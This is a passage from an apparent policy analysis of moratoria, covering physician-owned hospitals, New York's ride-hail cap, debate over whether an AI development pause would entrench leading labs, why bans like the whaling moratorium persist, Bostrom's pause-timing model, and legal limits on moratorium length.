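General hospitals wanted the exception closed. The American Hospital Association and the Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit chains, argued that doctor-owners sent healthy, well-insured patients to their own hospitals and left the costly ones to other hospitals. The concern about conflicts of interest was serious, and the general hospitals raising it were losing patients to the doctor-owned ones. The American Medical Association and the specialty hospitals opposed restrictions.

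In December 2003, Congress suspended the exception for new specialty hospitals for 18 months and ordered two studies. A new hospital could still open, but its owners could not refer Medicare patients to it, which removed most of the reason to build one. Hospitals already operating or under development were exempt, subject to limits on adding beds and physician investors.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, reported in March 2005 that the specialty hospitals treated less severely ill patients and fewer people on Medicaid, and that their costs per case were no lower than other hospitals'. But it also found that general hospitals had mostly made up for the lost business. It recommended extending the moratorium to January 2007 and correcting Medicare's payment rates, which were too high for the easier cases. The Department of Health and Human Services found that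 care in the cardiac hospitals was at least as good as in local general hospitals.

The moratorium expired in June 2005, and almost immediately the Medicare agency stopped enrolling new specialty hospitals while it reviewed its procedures. Congress wrote that suspension into law in February 2006, and it lasted until the department delivered its final report in August, which extended the original 18 months to 32. The terms at that point were fairly mild. The department planned to adjust payments for how sick patients were and to require hospitals to tell patients about physician ownership.

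That would have been a modest price of reentry, but the general hospitals kept lobbying. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 closed the exception to any physician-owned hospital that did not have a Medicare agreement by the end of that year. Existing hospitals could keep using the exception, but they could not add beds or operating rooms unless they met narrow criteria. The law applied to all physician-owned hospitals, including general ones, which the moratorium had not covered. The limits were still in force in 2025, despite repeated bills to repeal them.

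Research on quality and cost gives the limits mixed support. In *The Effects of Cardiac Specialty Hospitals on the Cost and Quality of Medical Care* (2006), Barro, Huckman and Kessler found that spending on cardiac patients was lower in markets that a specialty hospital had entered, without significantly worse outcomes. They also found that specialty hospitals attracted healthier patients and treated them more intensively. Nallamothu and colleagues (2007) reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that procedures to restore blood flow to the heart increased faster after a cardiac hospital opened, as one would expect if owners were ordering more of them. Blumenthal and colleagues (2015), writing in the *BMJ*, compared 219 physician-owned hospitals with nearly 2,000 others and found little difference in quality or cost, and no systematic avoidance of poorer patients.

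Medicare had also begun adjusting its payments for severity of illness in late 2007, which reduced the profit from selecting easy cases. Congress imposed the permanent limits after that change. Worries about overuse could still justify them, but the timing fits Yandle's account better than a bargain for reentry. The companies that wanted to build never got back into the market, and the general hospitals that had asked for the moratorium got stricter limits four years after it ended. That gap also makes it hard to credit the moratorium with the permanent limits. At most, it produced the studies and kept the issue in front of Congress.

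### Ride-hail licences in New York

Different groups gained from New York City's cap on ride-hail cars. By 2018 the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, most of them driven for apps such as Uber and Lyft. Yellow taxis need a medallion, a transferable permit, and the city limits the number of medallions to about 13,600. Medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014, but by 2018 many were selling for less than $200,000. Several drivers killed themselves that year, some of them deeply in debt.

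New York Mayor Bill de Blasio tried to cap ride-hail cars in 2015 but dropped the plan after a campaign by Uber. In 2018, Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, Via, offered a $100 million fund for struggling medallion owners if the city council abandoned a new version of the cap. In McChesney's terms, this was an offer to buy off a threat. The council turned it down, and in August it paused new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. Taxi drivers' groups, medallion owners and a guild of app drivers supported the cap.

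The same package of laws required the Taxi and Limousine Commission to set minimum pay for app drivers. From February 2019, the minimum was equivalent to $17.22 an hour after expenses. The commission calculated what a driver needed per mile and per minute with a passenger on board, then divided by the share of working time that drivers had passengers, initially 58%. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore had to pay the driver about $23. Without that division, the companies could have put many more cars on the streets and left drivers unpaid while they waited for passengers.

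These pay rules do not show that the moratorium gave the city leverage. The council enacted both at once, and accepting the pay floor did not get Uber any new licences. When the year ended in August 2019, the commission extended the cap and began reviewing it twice a year. The cap was still in place in 2025, though the commission had opened and closed exceptions to it.

The pay floor raised what drivers earned per trip, according to a 2020 evaluation by Koustas, Parrott and Reich. It also made driving work harder to get, because Uber and Lyft stopped taking on new drivers in the city and began locking existing ones out of the apps when demand was low. The companies also raised fares. It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the cap, because the pay floor took effect in the same week as a new state surcharge of $2.75 on most ride-hail trips in the busiest part of Manhattan.

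The cap let people who already held vehicle licences charge newcomers for access, though the size of their gain is less clear. Before the cap, a driver could license a car for a few hundred dollars. Afterwards, a newcomer could still get a driver's licence but had to rent a car from someone who already held a vehicle licence. Medallion owners did much worse. The cap kept out new competitors but left roughly 100,000 on the road, and medallion prices kept falling. In 2021, after the pandemic had cut ridership, the city had to help owners restructure their loans.

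Uber was the largest company in the market, but it fought the cap in court. Its business depended on a growing supply of cars, and most of the licences belonged to drivers and fleet owners rather than to Uber. The drivers acted more like the protected incumbents the theory describes. When the commission reopened licensing to electric cars in 2023, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance sued to stop it, arguing that more cars would cut its members' earnings. In 2021, the commission had closed an earlier exception for electric cars soon after Revel, a scooter company, announced a ride-hail service with 50 Teslas.

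The pay rule gave Uber an advantage it hadn't asked for. Lyft and a smaller competitor, Juno, sued in January 2019. Lyft objected that once the commission calculated the share of time drivers spent with passengers separately for each company, the largest network would have the busiest drivers and so the lowest required rate. This is Salop and Scheffman's mechanism, but it came from the formula, which Uber had not designed. Juno closed that November, and its owner blamed the city's rules. Since Juno was small and competing with two heavily funded companies, the rules may only have hastened its closure.

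### Whether an AI pause would protect the largest companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed slower development of the most capable AI models, and critics on the left and right accused them of protecting their own position. The critics' simplest argument is that a freeze preserves the current ranking. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. He said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the essay calling for a slower pace, and Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is currently winning the race.

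A freeze could also save the leading companies money. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that AI companies lose more money with each generation of their products and have no good way to stop customers from switching, and that a moratorium would solve this problem by removing the competition. In a related federal lawsuit, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

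David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, reversed the "price of reentry" argument. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own initiative if their models were so dangerous. "Demanding your preferred regulatory framework as the price of that will look like blackmail", he wrote. On this view, it is the companies that are setting conditions, by demanding regulation they like in return for slowing down.

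The libertarian Cato Institute also opposes a pause, but mostly for other reasons. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argues that people defending computer systems need the most capable models to stay ahead of attackers, and that several recent incidents came from badly configured tests. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, prefers measures that manage the risks "without shutting down innovation". Either argument could be right even if a pause hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than anyone else.

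Mittal argues that a pause would favor incumbents, comparing it with India's License Raj, the system of permits and quotas that the country began dismantling while he was growing up there. The government meant the system to direct scarce capital and keep the rich from dominating a poor country. But big companies hired lawyers and cultivated officials, and a licence itself became a competitive advantage. He expects the largest AI companies to do the same, because regulators would need their expertise to define what was banned.

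Mittal's argument has some historical support. In the 1960s the economist R. K. Hazari reported to India's Planning Commission that large business houses, the Birla group above all, had applied for many more licences than they used, which kept the capacity from competitors. But the License Raj covered most of Indian industry, including firms far smaller than any AI developer, and a company generally needed permission to expand as well as to enter. It is therefore a much better comparison for a permit system covering all AI development than for a limit on a handful of developers. Mittal himself supports "guardrails for the largest frontier models", so he evidently doesn't think every rule on AI protects the companies it covers.

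### What a threshold changes

Supporters of pacing can reply that the rules they want would apply only to the leading companies. In his essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei asks for regulation "that targets all US frontier AI companies". California's 2025 frontier AI law works roughly this way. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and the New York and Illinois lawmakers who joined him in calling for a slowdown are Baptists in Yandle's terms. They asked the leading companies to slow down under independent verification, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Wiener's office.

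Who gains from a moratorium depends on its design. If every developer has to stop, Bellamy's institute will still be six months behind when the freeze ends. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond today's best models, the institute can keep working and, at its present pace, catch up in about six months. The leaders would then lose their technical advantage but keep their customers and computers. They would lose more if their lead would otherwise have grown, and Sacks says both companies claim their lead is growing because their models help build the next ones. If that is true, a limit at the frontier would hurt them more than anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with his suspicion that they want it for profit.

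Larger companies still have an advantage over smaller ones above a threshold. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors. A safety programme costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million, and 0.04% from one with $50 billion. Thresholds can also change, and one set in computing operations will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. A limit on hardware would favour incumbents more directly. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, for example, companies that already had data centres would own something nobody else could build.

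Sacks's test, whether a company will slow down alone, cannot settle the dispute because a company that wanted a cartel would refuse, and so would one that sincerely feared its own models but expected a less careful rival to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same worry, that any lab slowing down alone would fall behind.

The specific rules that companies lobby for would be more informative. A company seeking protection from competition should want licensing requirements for smaller developers, restrictions on openly released models and rules with high fixed costs. A company worried mainly about the risks of frontier models should accept an exemption for developers well behind the frontier, even though that lets competitors catch up. Companies' conduct near the end of a pause would also be informative, because a company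 protected by the pause has reason to object to every proposal for lifting it.

Investors' reactions would add evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's stated motives. If a pause protects the leaders, their value should rise relative to smaller developers' on news that a pause is more likely. News of a frontier-only rule should raise it less, or lower it. The comparison would need care, because investors might also take the same news as a sign that the technology is more dangerous or more powerful than they had thought. Researchers could also measure how many months the followers trail the leaders before and during a pause. If the gap narrowed under a frontier-only limit, that would count heavily against the charge. A steady gap would be harder to interpret, because nobody would know how far the leaders would have pulled ahead without the pause.

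## Why some moratoria outlast their stated term

Firms protected by a moratorium have a reason to prolong it, but some moratoria last for decades without such firms' support. A moratorium's length depends largely on who must act to end it, how large a majority they need, whether an organised group is asking them to end it, and whether people have made investments that depend on the activity remaining halted.

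### Who has to act, and how many votes it takes

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that automatic expiry matters a great deal, because passing any law takes so much effort that the side that can win by doing nothing has a large advantage. The first US Congress debated this in 1789 while considering a tax on imports. Some members saw no need for an expiry date, since a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal, and Congress included an expiry date.

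If a moratorium expires automatically, its supporters have to win a vote to extend it, but if only a new law can lift it, its opponents have to win a vote to end it. Some moratoria depend instead on a condition largely outside both sides' control. California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear plants, for example, lasts until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste. A review date helps opponents less than it seems to, because the moratorium continues if the review is late or inconclusive.

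A supermajority rule strengthens whichever default is in place. Suppose a fisheries commission has 20 members, and 12 of them want to end a moratorium on salmon farms. If a simple majority can lift it, the farms reopen. If lifting it takes three quarters of the votes, the 12 are three votes short and the moratorium continues. But if the moratorium expires every year and renewing it takes three quarters, its eight supporters are seven votes short and the farms reopen.

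### Beneficiaries, investors and people who stop paying attention

A common explanation of persistence is that a policy creates beneficiaries, who then organise to defend it. In *Policy Persistence* (1995, revised version published 1999), Coate and Morris point out a gap in this account. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably organised well enough to obtain it. The subsidy would then exist today even if no earlier government had introduced it, so its earlier introduction does not explain why it exists now.

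Their own explanation is that people respond to a policy by making investments that are expensive to undo. Suppose a boat owner on the salmon coast can make a profit of 100 a season hauling cargo. Taking anglers out to catch wild salmon instead would earn 120 if a moratorium keeps salmon farms out of the bay and 80 without one. Converting the boat costs 10 in either direction.

Now the legislature has to decide whether to renew the moratorium for another season. If the owner still hauls cargo, renewal is worth 10 to her, because she would earn 120 instead of 100 but would first have to pay 10 to convert the boat. If she converted it last season, renewal is worth 30, because she would earn 120 with the moratorium and 90 without it, after paying 10 to convert the boat back.

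A politician also needs a smaller contribution from the owner to renew the moratorium once she has converted her boat from cargo to fishing trips. Suppose the moratorium costs everyone else on the coast 60 a season in lost jobs and higher fish prices. Renewal is worth 10 to her if the boat still carries cargo and 30 if she has converted it, so it lowers the coast's total income by 50 in the first case and 30 in the second. A politician who would sacrifice 2 of public income for 1 in campaign contributions would want 25 from her in the first case, when she would pay at most 10, and 15 in the second, when she would pay up to 30. The moratorium therefore continues only if there was one the season before, because only then would she have converted the boat. If conversion were free, renewal would be worth 20 to her in both cases, and the earlier moratorium would make no difference.

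This result depends on the assumption that the boat owner can lobby and the public cannot. Coate and Morris acknowledge that if the public were organised too, politicians would not adopt policies that cost more than they bring in.

Investment can also shorten a moratorium, because a company with idle farms will fight hard to reopen them. Companies still waiting to build may instead eventually give up their land and dismiss their staff.

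In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet" in the growth of American government. During the world wars and the Great Depression, the government took on new powers over the economy. It gave up many of them afterwards but stayed larger than it would have been at its earlier rate of growth. Agencies and legal precedents survived each crisis, but Higgs put more weight on changes in what people believed a government could and should do. His theory implies that after a moratorium the activity will resume but the inspectors will stay, even if nobody bargained over their presence. This is difficult to test on a single industry because government was already growing before each crisis, so some of the inspectors might have arrived anyway.

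A policy can also survive because people lose interest in it. Among American state referendums since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Voters were almost evenly divided on both groups, so the gap is mostly due to the result of the vote. Interest in a question probably peaks around the vote, and few people try to reopen it afterwards. There is little sign that the policies that passed won people over.

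### How often temporary laws lapse

Gersen disputes that temporary laws simply become permanent. He argues that a temporary law may be more or less likely to survive than a permanent one, depending on the circumstances, and his history includes many examples of temporary laws that expired and of ones that were extended. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, and nearly all of the early American riot acts expired after one to three years. But Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA Patriot Act in 2006, and Japan spent twenty years extending or re-enacting laws to help its textile industry adjust. Congress also repeatedly extended its 1998 moratorium on taxing internet access, then made it permanent.

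His account explains why expiry can help a law's opponents. Someone who dislikes a three-year law has little reason to campaign for repeal in the second year, because blocking the renewal in the third takes less effort. But he also allows that legislators may accept a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and examine it less carefully at renewal. A series of short laws could then keep a policy going that would have failed as a permanent law.

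The reversion point also affects renewal. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a law review article, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return, not on their opinion of the temporary one. A moratorium on salmon farms should therefore last longer if the old rules allowed anyone to open a farm than if they already required a licence and regular disease checks.

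The best-measured temporary laws are the state "sunset" laws of the 1970s, which close government agencies on a set date unless the legislature renews them. About half the states passed one after 1976. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* cites a National Conference of State Legislatures figure that about 13% of the agencies reviewed nationwide from 1976 to 1989 were terminated. Most of the agencies closed in Texas were minor. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of reviews) and another 54 (about 9%) while moving or merging their work.

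These rates may not be strong evidence of inertia, because a legislature that keeps its highway department after a review may do so because it wants roads. Most of the states' agencies had also built up years of work, staff and clients before their first review, which a year-old moratorium has not. No comparable rate for moratoria in general appears to exist.

Researchers disagree about how much expiry dates help. Supporters expect them to make legislators look at new evidence, but Kysar (2011) doubts that they give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The economic effects of sunset laws* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) finds that expiry dates work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is a real decision rather than a formality.

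### Two bans that Congress renewed every year

Congress often adds clauses called "riders" to its spending laws to forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. A rider normally expires with the spending law after a year. Starting in fiscal year 1982, Congress used riders to stop the Interior Department from leasing areas of seabed off California to oil companies. By the early 1990s the ban covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and part of the eastern Gulf of Mexico.

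The leasing ban formally expired every year, but legislators usually start from the previous year's text, and they have to pass some version of the spending bill to keep the government open. A rider therefore tends to stay in the bill unless someone makes a deliberate effort to remove it. Coastal politicians of both parties supported the ban, and cheap oil in the late 1980s and 1990s gave companies less reason to fight it.

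Petrol passed $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008. In July, President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban on drilling in the same waters and urged Congress to end its own. In September, the House passed a bill that would have replaced the rider with permanent terms. Companies could have drilled more than 100 miles from shore, or more than 50 miles if the nearest state agreed, and the largest of them would have lost some tax breaks. These terms came close to a literal price of reentry, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Democratic leaders needed Bush to sign a stopgap spending bill before the election, so they dropped the rider. The congressional ban lapsed on September 30 with no new rules in its place.

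The rider lapsed mainly because it had to be renewed every year. Gerry had worried that a president could block a repeal, but in 2008 the expiry date let a president block a renewal instead. High petrol prices gave Bush a reason to use that power and Democrats a reason not to resist. Drilling did not follow, because later administrations chose to keep those waters closed. The Obama administration cancelled a planned lease sale off Virginia after the blowout that led to the 2010 Gulf drilling moratorium, and the government held no sales off either coast through 2025.

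Congress used the same device in December 2015 against clinical germline editing, the alteration of embryos so that the resulting children would pass the changes on to their descendants. Ordinarily, a company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new treatment on people and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application involving an embryo with heritable changes and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, a technique that Britain legalised in 2015 for avoiding certain inherited diseases.

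Congress kept renewing this rider over the following decade. In 2019, a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee put it back within weeks. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins from edited embryos about six months earlier, and few legislators wanted the FDA to start accepting applications.

The rider has survived mainly because hardly anyone is organised to ask for its end. Most couples who risk passing on a known genetic disease can avoid it by screening their embryos, so few families need editing. Even in the gene-therapy industry, three scientific and trade bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025. Organised opposition to the rider could still emerge. By late 2025 a start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, and investors in the technique would have a reason to lobby.

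### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to complete a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990 and then consider setting other limits. But the zero limits had no expiry date, and changing them takes three quarters of the votes cast.

The International Whaling Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. Members then argued for years about the inspection and enforcement rules needed to accompany it. Accepting those rules would have been the "price of reentry" for whaling countries, but the talks reached an impasse in 2006 and the rules were never adopted.

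In June 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in place because lifting it required a three-quarters majority, or 49 of those 65 votes. That rule may have saved the moratorium, if everyone who voted for the declaration would also have voted to allow catches. The rule mattered less in 2018, when Japan's proposal to return to commercial whaling lost 41 to 27 and would have failed even if a simple majority had been enough to pass it.

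The moratorium survived the years when the commission was evenly split because it had no expiry date and the threshold for lifting it was high. It also lasted because many governments came to oppose commercial whaling whether or not the stocks had recovered, which is the sort of change in beliefs that Higgs described. Supporters could then defend the moratorium on moral grounds, even against critics who said it had outlived its scientific purpose.

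The commission could not force its members to stay or to comply. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Its departure eased the pressure for a compromise and removed a vote for ending the moratorium.

### Fracking in New York

New York's ban on fracking began as a delay. Companies wanted to drill for gas in the Marcellus Shale by pumping large volumes of water, sand and chemicals underground to crack the rock. In July 2008 Governor David Paterson told the state's environmental agency to update its environmental review first. The agency issued no permits for such wells during the review, which created a de facto moratorium with no end date.

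In 2010, New York's legislature passed a bill to suspend fracking permits until the following May. Governor Paterson vetoed it because it would also have stopped some conventional wells, and he ordered further review instead. The state's environmental agency had published a first draft of its review in 2009, and it published a revised draft in 2011. In 2012 it asked the Health Department for a separate assessment. The state's health commissioner said in December 2014 that there was too little evidence that fracking was safe, and the environmental agency formally prohibited it in June 2015. The legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020.

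The most important cause was that nothing could happen until the agency finished its review. Opponents could delay that by continuing to raise questions that officials felt obliged to study, without having to win a vote for a ban. Some of those questions were good, because research on the health effects was just beginning to appear.

In neighbouring Pennsylvania, companies drilled thousands of wells into the same rock, and landowners and local governments came to rely on the income. Companies in New York had little beyond their leases. Gas prices fell sharply after 2008, the leases began to run out, and in 2015 the state's highest court ruled that companies could not use the moratorium to extend leases that had expired. Well over a hundred towns had adopted bans or moratoria of their own. By the time the governor had to choose, the opponents were well organised and the industry had little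 to lose in the state. Collingridge would have predicted something close to this, since the state acted before the industry was entrenched.

The state might have rejected fracking even after a quicker review. But if the agency had approved even a few hundred wells in 2009, a ban in 2014 would have shut down a working industry, and the governor would have been much less likely to choose it.

### Whether a brief AI pause could become permanent

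The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper about when to develop AI far more capable than people. He lists 14 ways in which a pause on AI development, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. In the last, a moratorium that its supporters presented as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments extend it indefinitely without ever calling it permanent.

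In Bostrom's models, the best choice is often a short pause, of months or a few years, once developers can build such a system but before they deploy it fully. He worries that the pause might last longer than intended, for two reasons. First, people weigh immediate drawbacks far more heavily than distant ones, so they may keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter cold water a minute later. Second, even if people's preferences are consistent over time, those in charge may always be fairly young and healthy. Waiting would then always suit them better than it suits the old and the sick, and each generation of leaders would have its own reasons to delay.

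He expects competition to keep most pauses from becoming permanent. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A pause is most likely to become permanent under a strictly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

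Bostrom gives no probability for permanence, but his simplest timing model can show how much it would matter. The model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it arrived safely and cured ageing. If developers launch it after t years, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is then p(t), the average number of years left is:

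E(t) = 40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1400 · e^(−t/40) · (1 − p(t))

The first part is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the share who survive the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long lifespans that follow.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and safety research reduces it by 10% a year. Launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years of life. The best delay, about nine years, would give them about 910, but a permanent pause would give them 40. A nine-year pause is therefore better than an immediate launch if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 24%.

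If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20%, the best delay is only about eight months, and it adds less than one year to the average. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the pause becomes permanent would be enough to cancel that gain. In this model, even a small risk of permanence is a serious objection to a pause that adds little safety, but a much larger risk can be acceptable when the pause adds a lot.

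These figures depend heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan and on counting only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects the approach as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would have little reason to fear a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known holders of that view, propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

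Some advocates of a pause reply that Bostrom has misdescribed their proposal. They say a realistic global pause would have no fixed length, and governments would lift it once they agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This answers the charge of dishonesty but strengthens the worry about permanence, because agreement among all the major governments is a stricter requirement than the three-quarters majority that whaling countries never reached.

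The other causes of persistence suggest that an AI pause would be less likely to last. AI companies are rich and well organised, and they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment that a pause would leave underused. A pause in one country would face far more pressure to end than the germline rider ever has. An international ban with a high threshold for lifting could last longer, but the whaling countries' conduct suggests that governments that badly wanted AI would refuse to join or would withdraw.

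### Legal limits on the length of a moratorium

American landowners have tried to limit moratoria through the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In the leading case, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. The landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land automatically entitled them to compensation.

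The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. It held that judges must look at the circumstances of each case, including how much the owner loses and what the owner could reasonably have expected when buying the land. The Court feared that an automatic right to compensation would make officials rush their planning or abandon it. It added that moratoria of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it set no time limit.

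The case also shows that a moratorium's length can be hard to determine. When the agency adopted its plan in 1984, California sued, arguing that the plan allowed too much building, and a federal court blocked the plan. Many owners could not build until at least 1987. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in dissent that the ban had lasted almost six years, but the majority considered only the 32 months.

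Some states set firmer limits. In California, a city or county can adopt an emergency moratorium for 45 days and extend it to a maximum of two years. Adoption and each extension require a four-fifths vote of the council, so two opponents can block either on a council of five, seven or nine. Once the moratorium expires, the council cannot adopt another unless it is responding to different circumstances. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) cites New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota as states that expressly authorise local moratoria by law. New Hampshire limits them to a year. Minnesota usually does too, but allows some extensions. Where no statute sets a limit, courts often ask whether the length is reasonable, which according to Legal 500 generally seems to mean no more than 12 months.

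There is little systematic evidence on whether these limits work, but courts can enforce them. Los Angeles adopted a moratorium on new medical marijuana dispensaries in 2007. Hundreds opened anyway, many by applying for hardship exemptions. In October 2009 a judge ruled that the city had broken state law by extending the moratorium, and three months later the council passed a permanent ordinance limiting the number of dispensaries.

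A cap on the length of a moratorium does not limit the rules that follow, and may lead officials to adopt them sooner. A council whose moratorium must expire in two years has a strong reason to pass something by then, and it can pass a strict permanent rule with an ordinary majority. Officials can also announce a list of studies and finish only some of them. Legal 500 describes the consequences of unfinished work as uncharted and reports that there is still very little case law on data-centre moratoria.

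The four-fifths rule makes a moratorium harder to renew, just as the whaling commission's three-quarters rule makes one harder to lift. The effect of the four-fifths rule is hard to measure because a council that expects to lose the vote may never propose an extension. Comparing similar towns with and without such a rule would be more informative than counting failed votes. The state caps also don't limit the largest moratoria, because the caps bind cities and counties but not Congress, state agencies or the parties to a treaty.

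## Moratoria on research that ended in permanent oversight

Scientists who depend on public money are easy to stop, because the agency that funds them can withhold its grants. It can also attach rules to a grant at any time, with or without a moratorium. Several American research moratoria ended in permanent oversight, but they are limited evidence for the "price of reentry" argument because it is often doubtful that the government needed a moratorium to impose the rules.

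### Research on living fetuses

In April 1973, the Washington Post reported that advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had favoured funding studies of aborted fetuses that were still briefly alive. The Supreme Court had established a right to abortion three months earlier. Students from Catholic schools protested at the NIH campus, and the agency said it would not fund such work. Congress was already drafting a law to protect research subjects, largely because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The House voted overwhelmingly to add a ban on funding research on live fetuses outside the womb.

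The final law, the National Research Act of July 1974, contained a moratorium instead. It barred the Department of Health, Education and Welfare from supporting research on a living fetus, before or after an induced abortion, unless the purpose was to help that fetus survive. The moratorium would last until a new national commission made recommendations, whether or not anyone agreed with them. Congress told the commission to make them within about four months of its members taking office.

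Researchers held only five of the commission's 11 seats. The members took office in December 1974 and reported the following May. They recommended lifting the moratorium immediately and allowing research that might benefit the fetus or that posed minimal risk to it. They also recommended allowing some studies, within tight limits, on fetuses that were about to be aborted or were too undeveloped to survive. David Louisell, a law professor, dissented from that recommendation because he thought it sacrificed the fetus to the needs of society.

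The department issued rules in August 1975 that largely followed the commission's advice. Researchers could study a fetus in the womb to meet its own health needs, or to gain important knowledge they could not get any other way if the risk was minimal. They could not take part in deciding when or how an abortion took place, or offer a woman money to have one.

The moratorium probably didn't make these rules stricter. The department had published a draft covering fetal research in November 1973, eight months before the moratorium began, so it was going to regulate the subject anyway. The main alternative in Congress was the House's ban, and the moratorium may have helped researchers by giving legislators a milder option. The members who voted for a ban did not want the research to resume on any terms, so they were not seeking leverage.

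The rules on fetal research are still in force. Congress tightened them in 1985 by requiring the same limit on risk to the fetus whether the woman planned to have an abortion or to give birth. In 2001 the Department of Health and Human Services loosened them by no longer requiring the father's consent in many studies. The reason for the rules remains after fifty years, because Americans still disagree about what researchers owe a fetus.

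Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects at American universities and hospitals, are older than the National Research Act, although people sometimes credit the same episode with creating them. The Public Health Service had required committee review for its grants since 1966, and the department had turned that policy into regulations six weeks before the Act became law. The Act did require the boards, but its moratorium covered only fetal research. It never stopped researchers in other fields, such as heart disease, so they did not accept review as a condition of resuming work.

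The commission made its larger contribution after the moratorium ended. It published a report on review boards in 1978 and the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research, in 1979. The department used that work to rewrite its rules in 1981, and in 1991 more than a dozen other federal agencies adopted the core of those rules as the "Common Rule". A 2017 revision exempted more low-risk studies and ended yearly reviews for many others. Tuskegee explains this system much better than the fetal moratorium does.

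### The ethics board that ceased to exist

The 1975 rules that reopened fetal research also halted the department's funding of research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Under one clause, the department could not fund an IVF project until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it and given advice.

The department did not convene a board until 1978, after Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University had applied for a grant to study fertilised eggs. In May 1979 the board concluded that IVF research could be ethically acceptable, with conditions that included a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. Thousands of people wrote to the department, most of them objecting. The department never acted on the board's advice, let the board's charter and funding run out in 1980, and had still not given Soupart his grant when he died in 1981.

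The clause remained in force, so every application needed review by a board that did not exist. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations could have appointed a new board but did not, and opponents of embryo research did not have to win a vote to keep funding blocked. This de facto moratorium lasted until June 1993, when Congress repealed the requirement.

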